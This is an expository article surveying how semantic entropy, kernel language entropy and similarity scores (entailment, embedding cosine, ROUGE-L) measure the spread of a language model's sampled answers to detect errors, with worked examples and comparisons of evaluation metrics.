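# Measuring how far a language model's sampled answers spread in meaning: kernel, embedding and nearest-neighbor scores

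## Sampled answers, meaning groups and what the groups leave out

A large language model writes by drawing one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time from a probability distribution, so the same question can get a different answer on every run. If ten runs on a factual question give ten unrelated answers, most of them have to be wrong. Uncertainty quantification tries to turn signals like this into a number that warns of errors. One family of methods samples several answers to a question and measures how far they spread in meaning. The best-known of these methods, semantic entropy, groups answers that mean the same and takes the entropy of the groups' probabilities. Several successors skip the grouping and instead score how close each pair of answers is in meaning, usually from 0 to 1.

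### Why sample more than once

A language model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may correctly answer KRAS G12C on one run and incorrectly answer KRAS G12D on the next, with the same prompt. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to explain what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary because they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. Both answers are fluent, so someone who sees only one has little basis for judging it, but a few more samples reveal the arbitrariness.

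Meaning groups show only how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. A misconception absorbed from the training data comes out the same way every time, so the samples agree and any measure of spread is low. Farquhar and colleagues state explicitly that their method does not help with such errors, and a better measure of spread will not help either. Answers can also differ when all of them are correct. In an example from *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a model asked to name an animal that lives in the desert can name a different one on each run and be right every time.

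The sampling temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities, also matters. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so all the samples are identical. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) point out in *Generating with Confidence* that every method of this kind then gives degenerate results. Higher temperatures make the answers more varied but less accurate. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, got their best results at 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues later used ten samples at temperature 1, plus one answer at 0.1, which they treat as the model's best attempt and mark right or wrong. Much of the later work copies this set-up.

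### From word sequences to meanings

The obvious measure of spread is the entropy of the model's distribution over answers. For a question $x$ and possible answers $s$, with natural logarithms,

$$H(S \mid x) = -\sum_{s} p(s \mid x)\,\ln p(s \mid x).$$

The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities. The entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out.

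The sum runs over strings of words, so it counts two wordings of the same answer as separate outcomes. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" probability 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, and the entropy is 0.94. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome" at the same probability, the entropy is still 0.94, although 90% of the probability is now on one meaning. Adding the probabilities of the two Paris answers before computing the entropy lowers it to 0.33.

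Semantic entropy is that second calculation. If the samples fall into $M$ groups $C_1, \dots, C_M$, then

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{M} p(C_k \mid x)\,\ln p(C_k \mid x), \qquad p(C_k \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_k} p(s \mid x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{s \in C_j} p(s \mid x)}.$$

The denominator makes the group probabilities sum to one, which they otherwise would not, because the samples never cover everything the model might have written. In practice, Farquhar and colleagues also replace each answer's log-probability with its average per token, so that long answers are not scored as improbable just because of their length. They concede that this step has some empirical success but little theory behind it.

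An entailment model forms the groups. It classifies one text as entailing, contradicting or neutral to another. Two answers share a group if each entails the other in the context of the question. The usual algorithm goes through the answers in order, compares each with the first member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches.

Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from the largest OPT model they used, which was released in 2022 and has 30 billion parameters. On trivia questions, the answers had an average of 1.89 distinct meanings when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. On questions about a supplied passage, the averages were closer, at 1.27 when it was right and 1.77 when it was wrong.

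Many commercial models do not expose their token probabilities. Discrete semantic entropy needs only the texts. It takes each group's share of the $n$ samples as its probability:

$$\mathrm{DSE}(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{M} \frac{|C_k|}{n}\,\ln \frac{|C_k|}{n}.$$

Ten answers that split into groups of seven, two and one have an entropy of 0.80. The entropy is lowest, at 0, when all the answers are in one group, and highest, at $\ln n$, when each of the $n$ answers is in its own group. For ten answers, the maximum is 2.30.

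The discrete form of semantic entropy tends to be too low because small samples often miss rare meanings. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared it with semantic entropy computed from 100 samples and found that it was too low on average at the usual sample sizes. If the frequencies of meanings follow Zipf's law (the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on), ten samples should miss at least one meaning whenever there are more than four. This may be less of a problem for detecting errors, which depends only on the order of the scores, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the two forms performed about equally well.

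### Two losses of a hard partition

Sorting answers into separate groups assumes that sameness of meaning is an equivalence relation. This implies that any two answers either mean the same thing or don't, and that if A means the same as B and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) calls this the strongest assumption about sampled answers that any type of semantic relation requires.

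An entailment model's matches are not always transitive. Suppose a classifier matches answer $a$ with $b$ and $b$ with $c$, but not $a$ with $c$. If $a$ comes first, the algorithm above produces the groups $\{a, b\}$ and $\{c\}$, and the discrete entropy is 0.64. If $b$ comes first, the same three answers form one group and the entropy is 0. More generally, *Position* (2026) argues that splitting one consistent answer into several groups inflates the score, while *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) warns that grouping distinct meanings together deflates it.

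Even if every answer were sorted into the correct group, the groups would not record how far apart their meanings are. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) note in *Kernel Language Entropy* that semantic entropy treats "apple" as equally different from "granny smith" and "house". In one real case, Llama 2 Chat 70B was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the answers went into different groups, and Farquhar and colleagues list the result as a false alarm.

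The partition also discards the spread within a group. Seven copies of one sentence count the same as seven answers that each barely passed the entailment test. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, argue that this is why semantic entropy does worse than their own score on questions with few groups. That is plausible, but they compare two whole methods, which does not isolate the effect. Measuring spread within groups also carries a risk that measuring distance between groups does not. Semantic entropy was designed to ignore differences in wording within a group, and if a score counts them again, paraphrasing could raise it even when the model is not uncertain about the meaning.

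Both losses get worse as answers get longer, because longer answers rarely entail each other in both directions. On five question-answering datasets, Nguyen and colleagues measured average answers of 4.1 words from Llama-3.1-8B and 4.9 from Phi-3-mini, against 2.3 from the older Llama2-7B. On one of the datasets the rank correlation between answer length and number of groups was 0.83. In the limit every answer sits alone, each group has a share of $1/n$, and

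$$\mathrm{DSE}(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{n} = \ln n,$$

whatever the answers are. Semantic entropy with token probabilities does not freeze in this way, but it falls back to an entropy over individual answers, which is where the Paris problem began.

Discrete semantic entropy doesn't account for how similar the groups are to each other. Take four answers to one question, each in its own group, with every pair equally similar at some value $s$. In case A, $s = 0.8$, and the answers might be "1998", "autumn 1998", "October 1998" and "1 October 1998". In case B, $s = 0.1$, and the answers might be four unrelated functions for the same protein, which is roughly what Llama 2 Chat 70B produced when Farquhar and colleagues asked about STARD10. The values of $s$ are chosen for illustration, and real similarities would never be so even. Discrete semantic entropy is $\ln 4 = 1.386$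 in both cases.

### Embeddings, kernels and eigenvalues

To tell case A from case B, a method needs the number $s$, and it can get one in several ways. It can keep the entailment model's probabilities instead of rounding them to a verdict. Or it can use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long, that a trained encoder assigns to a text, so that texts close in meaning get nearby vectors. The usual way to compare two such vectors $u$ and $v$ is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

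$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The vectors in case A would be about 37 degrees apart, and those in case B about 84 degrees. A high similarity doesn't guarantee that two sentences agree in meaning, because an encoder can place contradictory sentences close together.

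The pairwise similarities of the four answers fill a table, or matrix:

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & s & s & s \\ s & 1 & s & s \\ s & s & 1 & s \\ s & s & s & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A matrix like this stretches or shrinks certain directions without turning them, and the stretch factors are its eigenvalues. The factor is $1 + 3s$ for the direction that weights all four answers equally, and $1 - s$ for the three remaining directions, which contrast answers with one another. Case A therefore has eigenvalues 3.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and case B has 1.3, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. Both sets sum to 4. Four identical answers would give 4, 0, 0 and 0, and four wholly dissimilar ones would give 1, 1, 1 and 1. The eigenvalues therefore show whether the answers have nearly one meaning or nearly four, with no need to sort the answers into groups. Kernel language entropy is an entropy computed from these eigenvalues.

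That works only if no eigenvalue is negative, because the eigenvalues are used as probabilities. A symmetric similarity function whose matrix never has a negative eigenvalue is called a kernel. Cosine similarity is always a kernel, but a yes-or-no entailment judgment may not be. For example, scoring the three answers from earlier as 1 where the classifier matches them and 0 where it does not gives a matrix with eigenvalues 2.41, 1 and −0.41.

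### How to tell whether a score works

Researchers test an uncertainty score by checking whether high values go with wrong answers. They mostly use three measures, and four made-up questions can illustrate all three.

| Question | Uncertainty score | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | wrong |
| 2 | 0.8 | right |
| 3 | 0.6 | wrong |
| 4 | 0.2 | right |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. The table has four wrong-right pairs, and three are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, as does a score that equals $\ln n$ on every question.

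AUARC, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, measures the accuracy of a system that declines to answer the questions it scores as most uncertain. Farquhar and colleagues use the same idea under the name AURAC. With nothing rejected, accuracy in the table is 0.5. Rejecting the most uncertain questions one at a time gives 0.67, then 0.5, then 1. The average of the four values, a rough stand-in for the area, is 0.67. An oracle that rejected the wrong answers first would reach 0.79, and random rejection would stay at 0.5. The measure has a practical meaning, but it depends heavily on the model's initial accuracy. In the trivia results of Lin and colleagues, random rejection with GPT-3.5 scores 87.4 out of 100, while a perfect oracle with the much weaker OPT scores only 54.7. AUARC can therefore compare methods on one model and dataset, but differences between models mostly reflect how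 accurate the models are.

The prediction-rejection ratio, PRR, corrects for this. It is the share of the possible gain over random rejection that a score achieves, and *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) defines it as

$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{unc}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{rnd}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{oracle}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{rnd}}},$$

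where the three areas belong to the uncertainty score, random rejection and the oracle. In the table it is $(0.67 - 0.5)/(0.79 - 0.5)$, or 0.57. Random scores get 0 and perfect ones 1, and *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) prefers PRR because it holds up when right and wrong answers are unequal in number. It also accepts graded quality in place of right and wrong, which suits translation and summarization. Some studies stop the curve early: *Why Don't You Know?* caps rejection at 75%, on the ground that nobody deploys a system that refuses everything.

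By these measures, semantic entropy was a real improvement over entropy on word sequences. Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for word-sequence entropy across 30 combinations of task and model. The models were Llama 2, Falcon and an early Mistral, all from 2023, so these figures are weak evidence about current systems. Results also depend on the mix of questions. On newer models, including GPT-4.1, *Why Don't You Know?* reports an average PRR for semantic entropy of 0.589 on questions with a single correct answer and 0.429 on matched questions with several.

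Semantic entropy is a per-question score, which gives one value for all the sampled answers to a question, while a per-answer score gives each answer its own value. A simple per-answer score is the share of samples in the answer's group. When ten answers split into groups of seven, two and one, the semantic entropy is 0.80 and the per-answer scores are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Lin and colleagues call per-question scores uncertainty and per-answer scores confidence, and they object to the habit of using uncertainty to judge particular answers. When they graded every sample separately, the per-answer scores generally did better, as one would expect, since a per-question score cannot rank two answers to the same question. Most other studies grade only one low-temperature answer per question, so they don't test for this weakness, and their results are not directly comparable with those from grading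 every sample.

### Sample, compare, combine

Lin and colleagues describe a three-step procedure that fits nearly all of these methods: sampling several answers, scoring the similarity of every pair, and combining the scores into one number for the question or for each answer. In *SIMBA UQ*, Bhattacharjya, Ganesan and colleagues (2025) build on this procedure and state its underlying assumption that an answer is more likely to be right if it resembles the other samples. Discrete semantic entropy is the special case that rounds every comparison to yes or no and then combines the results through group sizes. Without the rounding, even a plain average over pairs, the crudest way of combining scores, separates case A (0.8) from case B (0.1). Lin and colleagues tried three similarity scores with three ways of combining them, one of which amounts to this average, and found that the choice of similarity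 score generally mattered more than the way of combining.

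## How the similarity of two answers is scored

The similarity score for two answers usually comes from an entailment model's probabilities, the cosine similarity of the answers' embeddings, or a count of the words they share. These methods can give very different scores to the same two answers.

### Entailment probabilities

An entailment model takes both texts together and gives each of its three labels a probability. The simplest graded score is the probability of entailment. Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024), in *Semantic Density*, give partial credit for neutrality as well. They set the squared distance between two answers at 0 if the answers are equivalent, 1/2 if they are unrelated and 1 if they contradict each other. Subtracting the expected squared distance from 1 gives a similarity:

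$$s(a,b) = 1 - \left(p_{\text{contradict}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_{\text{neutral}}\right) = p_{\text{entail}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_{\text{neutral}}.$$

Suppose the probabilities are 0.5 for entailment, 0.4 for neutrality and 0.1 for contradiction. The entailment probability alone gives a similarity of 0.5, while this formula, which adds half the neutrality probability, gives 0.7. The formula also gives contradictory answers a score of 0 and unrelated ones 0.5, whereas the entailment probability is near 0 for both.

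Short answers mean little without their question, so Qiu and Miikkulainen put the prompt in front of each answer before comparing them. The order of the two texts also matters, because "1 October 1998" entails "1998" but not the reverse. Lin and colleagues therefore average the entailment probabilities in the two directions to get a symmetric score. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.15, for example, would give a score of 0.55.

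Each comparison takes a separate pass through the classifier. Ten answers form 45 pairs, so comparing each pair in both directions takes 90 passes, and twenty answers need 380. Qiu and Miikkulainen consider that this uses little compute compared with sampling the answers, because the classifier is much smaller than the language model. Their method scores one answer against the others, so the number of passes grows only in proportion to the number of samples.

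A more basic problem is that an entailment probability measures the classifier's confidence in a label. A value of 0.6 may mean only that the classifier is uncertain between entailment and neutrality, not that the two meanings are 60% alike. Sankalpana, Vipulanandan and colleagues (2026) similarly object in *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* that training on three coarse labels does not produce a fine-grained measure of similarity. Most methods also depend on the same classifier. In the benchmark of *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), semantic entropy, semantic density, kernel language entropy and several of Lin and colleagues' scores all use one version of DeBERTa, a model family from 2020. If that classifier consistently misjudges some kinds of answers, the error affects all of these methods, and comparing them with one another won't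 reveal it.

### Cosine similarity of embeddings

An encoder processes each answer separately, so ten answers need ten passes, usually in a single batch. The cosine of two vectors is the same in either order, so there are only 45 cosines to compute, which takes almost no time.

Including the question is harder with embeddings. In *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings*, Grewal, Bonilla and Bui (2024) encode only the answers, using Sentence-BERT, an encoder from 2019. Sankalpana and colleagues put the question before each answer because a bare name or number carries little meaning on its own. Qiu and Miikkulainen point out that this produces a vector for the question and answer together, rather than the desired vector for the answer given the question. The shared question text probably also raises all the cosine similarities, especially when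 the question is long and the answers are short.

### Word overlap

ROUGE-L, a measure from 2004 for grading summaries, looks for the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has $L(a,b)$ words and the texts have $|a|$ and $|b|$ words, the usual balanced form is

$$\text{ROUGE-L}(a,b) = \frac{2\,L(a,b)}{|a| + |b|}.$$

The word-overlap score is symmetric, ignores the question and takes almost no compute, but it doesn't account for meaning. "1998" has one word and "1 October 1998" has three; they share one, so they score 0.5. "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D" have two words each and share one, so they also score 0.5, although the two dates are compatible and the two drug targets are not. "1998" and "1999" score 0, and treating different years as completely dissimilar is an advantage on short factual answers.

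### Three pairs of answers

Grewal and colleagues argue that two-way entailment is too strict, using three pairs of answers that fail the entailment test but have high cosine similarities. The ROUGE-L values in the table come from the formula above, not from their paper.

| Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Cosine | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mitochondria produce energy for the cells. | Mitochondria provides energy to cells in the body. | 0.974 | 0.40 |
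| Heating ice will eventually boil after becoming water. | When ice is heated, it melts into water before boiling. | 0.893 | 0.22 |
| Mammals are warm-blooded and have hair or fur. | All mammals (like humans and dogs) are warm-blooded creatures with hair. | 0.927 | 0.48 |

The mitochondria pair supports their case well. The phrase "in the body" makes the second sentence slightly more specific, so entailment fails in one direction, but hardly anyone would call the two answers different.

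The ice pair is less clear. The question is what happens when you heat ice. One answer is that it eventually boils, and the other is that it melts. These are compatible but don't mean quite the same thing. The encoder may have given them a cosine of 0.893 because it captured what they have in common, or because it missed how they differ. A cosine for two answers that plainly disagree would help to settle this and show whether 0.893 is high, but Grewal and colleagues consider all three example pairs close in meaning.

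### What embeddings miss

Two answers with opposite meanings can get a very high similarity score. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two versions of a long sentence about Fulbright grants differ only in the words "very well" and have a cosine of 0.96. Negating one of the sentences gives 0.98. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) includes a similar warning about "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour".

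Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, attributes how often this happens to cosine similarity mostly following the wording, since reversing an instruction may take one word while restating it faithfully can replace nearly every word. Frias audited a safety check in production use that treated any rewrite with a cosine above 0.60 as the same instruction. The check approved all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and the lowest cosine among them was 0.832. One rewrite, which scored 0.96, turned an order to withhold a study drug from patients with chest tightness into an order to administer it. ROUGE-L doesn't prevent this either, since it gives 0.91 when only the first of the sentence's eleven words changes. The check did worse on changed quantities, and on "must" weakened to "should", than on negation.

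Frias also found that tests exaggerate the problem when they don't control for shared wording. When the reversals kept most of the original words and the paraphrases kept few, every reversal had a higher cosine than every paraphrase in 13 of 18 combinations of encoder set-up and task. When Frias matched the amount of shared wording, the chance that a pair with the same meaning scored higher than a pair with opposite meanings ranged from 0.44 to 0.815 across nine encoder set-ups. On reversals and paraphrases that both shared most of their words with the original, the best two encoders reached between 0.79 and 0.90. The test sets were small, with ten pairs per condition and one annotator, but they suggest that good encoders do represent negation and that differences in wording outweigh it in the score. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) similarly reports that, in encoders trained on images and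 text, adding "not" moves the text vector in a fairly consistent direction, by about 31% of its length, but this information is lost in the similarity score.

Sampled answers often share nearly all their words even though they contradict each other, which makes their similarity hard to score. For example, a language model that answers in full sentences may repeat the same sentence on every run and change only the year or the name.

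Embedding models have a separate weakness with numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 embedding models 1,000 questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number, here a 20% stake and a 5% stake. The right answer had the higher cosine with the question 54% of the time, averaged over all the number formats they tried, when guessing would give 50%. On four-digit integers the average was exactly 50%. Years are four-digit integers, but the study left out date comparisons as too complex, so its evidence on dates is indirect. The test is also harder than what an uncertainty score needs. An encoder that can't tell which of 20% and 5% is "over 15%" could still give them clearly different vectors, which is enough to detect that two sampled answers disagree.

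For swapped names, Frias cites older evidence from PAWS, a 2019 collection of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning, for example because two names have switched places. Models failed on such pairs until researchers trained them on similar ones.

Answers that have little in common can also have high cosines. Sankalpana and colleagues convert the distance between two embeddings into a similarity, using an adjustable bandwidth that sets how fast similarity falls with distance. They got the best results at 0.1, the narrowest bandwidth they tried, which turns a cosine of 0.95 between vectors of length one into a similarity of less than 0.01. They report that at wider bandwidths, even answers with different meanings came out as fairly similar. This suggests that with their encoder, different answers to one question mostly have high cosines. Putting the same question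 in front of every answer probably contributes. The illustrative value of 0.1 for case B, the four unrelated protein functions, would be unusually low for a raw cosine in such a space.

### How far newer encoders help

Newer encoders built from large language models do somewhat better on numbers, but they don't fix the problem. In tests by Deng and colleagues, the newer encoders averaged 56%, against 51% for the older type. The gain depends heavily on the number format. NV-Embed-v2 reached 74% on decimals such as 0.8. On ordinary integers from 1 to 999, it reached only 52% and gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct reached 51%, at most a few points above chance.

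The choice of encoder matters more on reversed meanings, where results ranged from 0.44 to 0.815. But Frias found that a better encoder did not fix the production check. With one of the two best encoders in place of the original, the check's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful rewrites) was 0.433 on new texts, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The best cosine threshold for separating same from opposite meanings also shifted by 0.11 to 0.56 depending on how many words the texts shared, so no fixed threshold works well. Uncertainty scores that average cosines don't use a threshold, but the same shift affects them. A cosine of 0.9 between two long, similarly worded answers is weaker evidence of agreement than the same cosine between two answers with few words in common.

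*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) also describes fine-tuning encoders to separate negated and hedged statements from plain ones, using sets of three sentences written by a language model. Frias recommends testing any such encoder on texts by someone who did not write the training or tuning examples, because an entailment model tried as a replacement for cosine separated faithful from unfaithful rewrites with an AUROC of 0.831 on the original examples but only 0.533 on examples from a separate writing session. This suggests that entailment models are not necessarily a safe choice, even though they are supposed to be good at detecting contradictions.

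Neither kind of score can detect certain errors. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) covers a different task, checking answers against retrieved documents, and reports that embedding-based detectors had a false-positive rate of 100% on one set of plausible ChatGPT errors, even with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. GPT-4 as a judge had a false-positive rate of 7% on the same data. A capable language model could presumably compare sampled answers better too, but at a much higher price per pair.

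### Changing the similarity function and nothing else

Blind spots matter only if they make error detection worse, and the cleanest test is to keep a method fixed and change the similarity function. Nguyen and colleagues did this for their nearest-neighbor score, using answers from Phi-3-mini. They compared ROUGE-L, the entailment model and a 7-billion-parameter embedding model that had ranked first on MTEB, a broad benchmark for encoders. The table gives the PRR, averaged over two summarization datasets and two translation datasets.

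| Task | Quality measure | Embeddings | Entailment | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | BERTScore | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Summarization | ROUGE-L | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Translation | BERTScore | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Translation | ROUGE-L | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Counting shared words did better than a large neural encoder in summarization and about equally well in translation, possibly because of how Nguyen and colleagues measured quality. Both of their measures grade an output by its closeness to a reference text. ROUGE-L counts shared words, and BERTScore compares the embeddings of individual words in context (*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, 2025). Either can give a low grade to a good summary in unusual words. If the samples vary in wording, the graded output is also less likely to match the wording of the reference, so word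 overlap among the samples would predict the grade without detecting any factual error. ROUGE-L kept its advantage when BERTScore graded the outputs, so the advantage doesn't depend on using the same formula for both similarity and quality. But the two measures are too alike for this result to rule out the explanation that both reward matching wording.

A different quality measure gives a better test. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) introduces CoCoA, a family of scores that multiply a measure of the model's uncertainty about an answer by the answer's average dissimilarity to other samples. The study tried four similarity functions: ROUGE-L; an entailment model; AlignScore, a model trained to check whether two texts agree in their information; and a cross-encoder, which takes both texts together like an entailment model but returns a single similarity.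 The table averages the PRR of one CoCoA variant over three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It covers one summarization dataset (XSum), two translation datasets and two question-answering datasets.

| Similarity function | XSum | Translation | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Entailment | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
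| Cross-encoder | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| *Quality measure* | *AlignScore* | *COMET* | *AlignScore* | *AlignScore* |

On XSum, which is also one of Nguyen and colleagues' two summarization datasets, ROUGE-L ranks last for all three models. AlignScore ranks first on average, but it is also the quality measure, which fits the suspicion that a similarity function looks best when it resembles the grader. That can't be the whole explanation, because AlignScore also graded the two question-answering datasets and did not rank first on either. In translation, the grader was COMET, a trained metric for translation quality, and ROUGE-L still beat entailment in five of six combinations of model and dataset. Word overlap therefore seems to have some real value in translation, where good outputs for one source sentence tend to share many words. Its lead in Nguyen and colleagues' summarization results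 looks more like a product of the grading, although the two studies used different models and uncertainty scores.

Nguyen and colleagues also used ROUGE-L as the similarity function for question answering, where they counted an answer as correct if its word-level overlap with the reference passed 50%. They compared similarity functions only on summarization and translation, so their results don't show how much of their lead in question answering comes from using word overlap to measure both similarity and correctness.

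The choice makes less difference in other studies. Sankalpana and colleagues replaced the entailment model in kernel language entropy with an embedding model from the BGE family and left the later steps unchanged. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, their version had the highest average AUROC, at 0.793, but it largely tied with semantic entropy in head-to-head comparisons. The answers came from 7-billion-parameter Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral models of 2023. They were also short, which may hide weaknesses that appear in longer sentences. For language models that generate text by diffusion, refining many tokens in parallel, *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that replacing a cross-encoder with an entailment model lowered one method's average performance by 3% and left another's unchanged. Bhattacharjya and colleagues found much the same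 trends with ROUGE-L, ROUGE-1 and the Jaccard coefficient, but all three count shared words, so the result doesn't show how measures of word overlap compare with measures of meaning.

### Choosing and combining encoders

Contrastive semantic similarity (CSS), introduced by Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2024), uses the text encoder from CLIP, a computer vision model trained on about 400 million pairs of images and captions to give matching pairs similar vectors. CSS multiplies the vectors of two answers coordinate by coordinate, which gives 512 products. For vectors of length one, the sum of these products would be the cosine similarity, but CSS instead reduces them to 64 values with principal component analysis and derives a single weight for the pair from those values. It then combines the weights in the same three ways that Lin and colleagues combined scores.

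Ao and colleagues tested CSS on LLaMA, OPT and GPT-3.5, all models from 2022 and 2023. CSS's AUARC was on average 1.5% to 2% higher than that of entailment scores. The AUROC results were less consistent. For GPT-3.5, entailment did better on TriviaQA (0.834 against 0.823) and Natural Questions (0.813 against 0.800), using the best way of combining in each case. Learning about language from captions seems an odd choice, so Ao and colleagues also tried BERT, DeBERTa and Sentence-BERT in place of CLIP. On TriviaQA answers from LLaMA, these three had AUROCs between 0.862 and 0.870, against 0.872 for CLIP. This gap, on one dataset, is too small to show that training on images helps. CSS was also slower than entailment in their implementation, at 2.3 seconds per pair against 1.2, so embeddings are not always faster.

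A method can also use more than one kind of score. In *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) measure the consistency of sampled answers with both Sentence-BERT cosines and entailment probabilities. They consider the two complementary because cosines capture paraphrases and entailment can detect contradictions that cosines miss. That is reasonable, but they don't report separate results for each score, so the benefit of using both is unknown. For languages without a good encoder, *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) offers a kernel that compares sequences directly.

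Several encoders can also contribute to one kernel. If encoder $i$ gives the matrix of similarities $K_i$, a weighted average

$$K = \sum_i \alpha_i K_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1,$$

is again a kernel, because averaging matrices without negative eigenvalues cannot create one. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *The Maximum von Neumann Entropy Principle*, propose choosing the weights that make the von Neumann entropy as large as possible, on the ground that this commits to the least structure beyond what is known. They tested the idea on image classification, where the mixture beat each of four image encoders on four benchmarks, with 85.1% accuracy on ImageNet against 81.8% for the best single encoder.

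If this rule were applied to sampled answers, with weights chosen separately for each question, it would always favor the encoder that shows the most disagreement, even one that scores paraphrases as too dissimilar. Suppose one encoder gives every pair of four answers a similarity of 0.8 and another gives every pair 0.4. Entropy rises as similarity falls, so the rule would put all the weight on the second encoder. Choosing one set of weights for a whole dataset would reduce this effect, but the rule would still favor encoders that show more spread, whether or not the spread is related to errors.

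## Kernel language entropy

Kernel language entropy puts the similarities between sampled answers into a matrix and computes the entropy of the matrix's eigenvalues. Nikitin and colleagues designed it for answers that are close in meaning but not equivalent. In one example, they asked Llama 2 70B Chat who introduced the principle of uniformitarianism in geology. All the answers correctly named James Hutton, but some added that he was Scottish, and others gave a date or explained the principle. The entailment model classified only two of the answers as equivalent, so semantic entropy was high even though Llama was right. Nikitin and colleagues found this example by looking for questions that the two methods ranked very differently, so it shows the intended advantage but not how often it arises.

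### Von Neumann entropy

The eigenvalues of any matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, which is called the trace. The four-answer matrix from earlier has four ones on its diagonal, so dividing it by 4 gives a trace of 1. A kernel has no negative eigenvalues, so after this scaling they form a probability distribution. Von Neumann entropy is the Shannon entropy of that distribution:

$$\mathrm{VNE}(K) = -\operatorname{Tr}(K \ln K) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i, \qquad 0 \ln 0 = 0.$$

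In case A, where every pair of answers has a similarity of 0.8, the scaled eigenvalues are 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, and the entropy is

$$-0.85 \ln 0.85 - 3 \times 0.05 \ln 0.05 = 0.59.$$

In case B, where every pair has a similarity of 0.1, the eigenvalues are 0.325, 0.225, 0.225 and 0.225, and the entropy is 1.37. Discrete semantic entropy is 1.386 in both cases. The exponential of von Neumann entropy can be read as an effective number of distinct items, and Wu and Farnia note that a diversity measure called the Vendi score works this way. By that measure, case A has about 1.8 distinct meanings and case B about 3.9.

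The eigenvalues are easiest to interpret as probabilities of separate meanings when the answers fall into clean groups. For example, ten answers might split into groups of seven, two and one, with a similarity of 1 within each group and 0 between groups. Dividing the similarity matrix by 10 gives nonzero eigenvalues of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Each eigenvalue is one group's share of the answers, and its eigenvector is nonzero only for that group's members. With partial similarities, the eigenvectors mix answers from different groups. In case A, one eigenvector represents what all four answers have in common and has an eigenvalue of 0.85, while the other three represent contrasts between the answers and have eigenvalues of 0.05 each.

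Nikitin and colleagues take their interpretation of these values from quantum physics, where von Neumann entropy measures how mixed the state of a system is. They treat each answer as a mixture of pure meanings. When the groups overlap, this is only an analogy. The three contrasts in case A have equal eigenvalues, so many different sets of directions describe them equally well, and the directions need not match meanings a reader would recognize. The score is the same whichever set is used, because it depends only on the eigenvalues.

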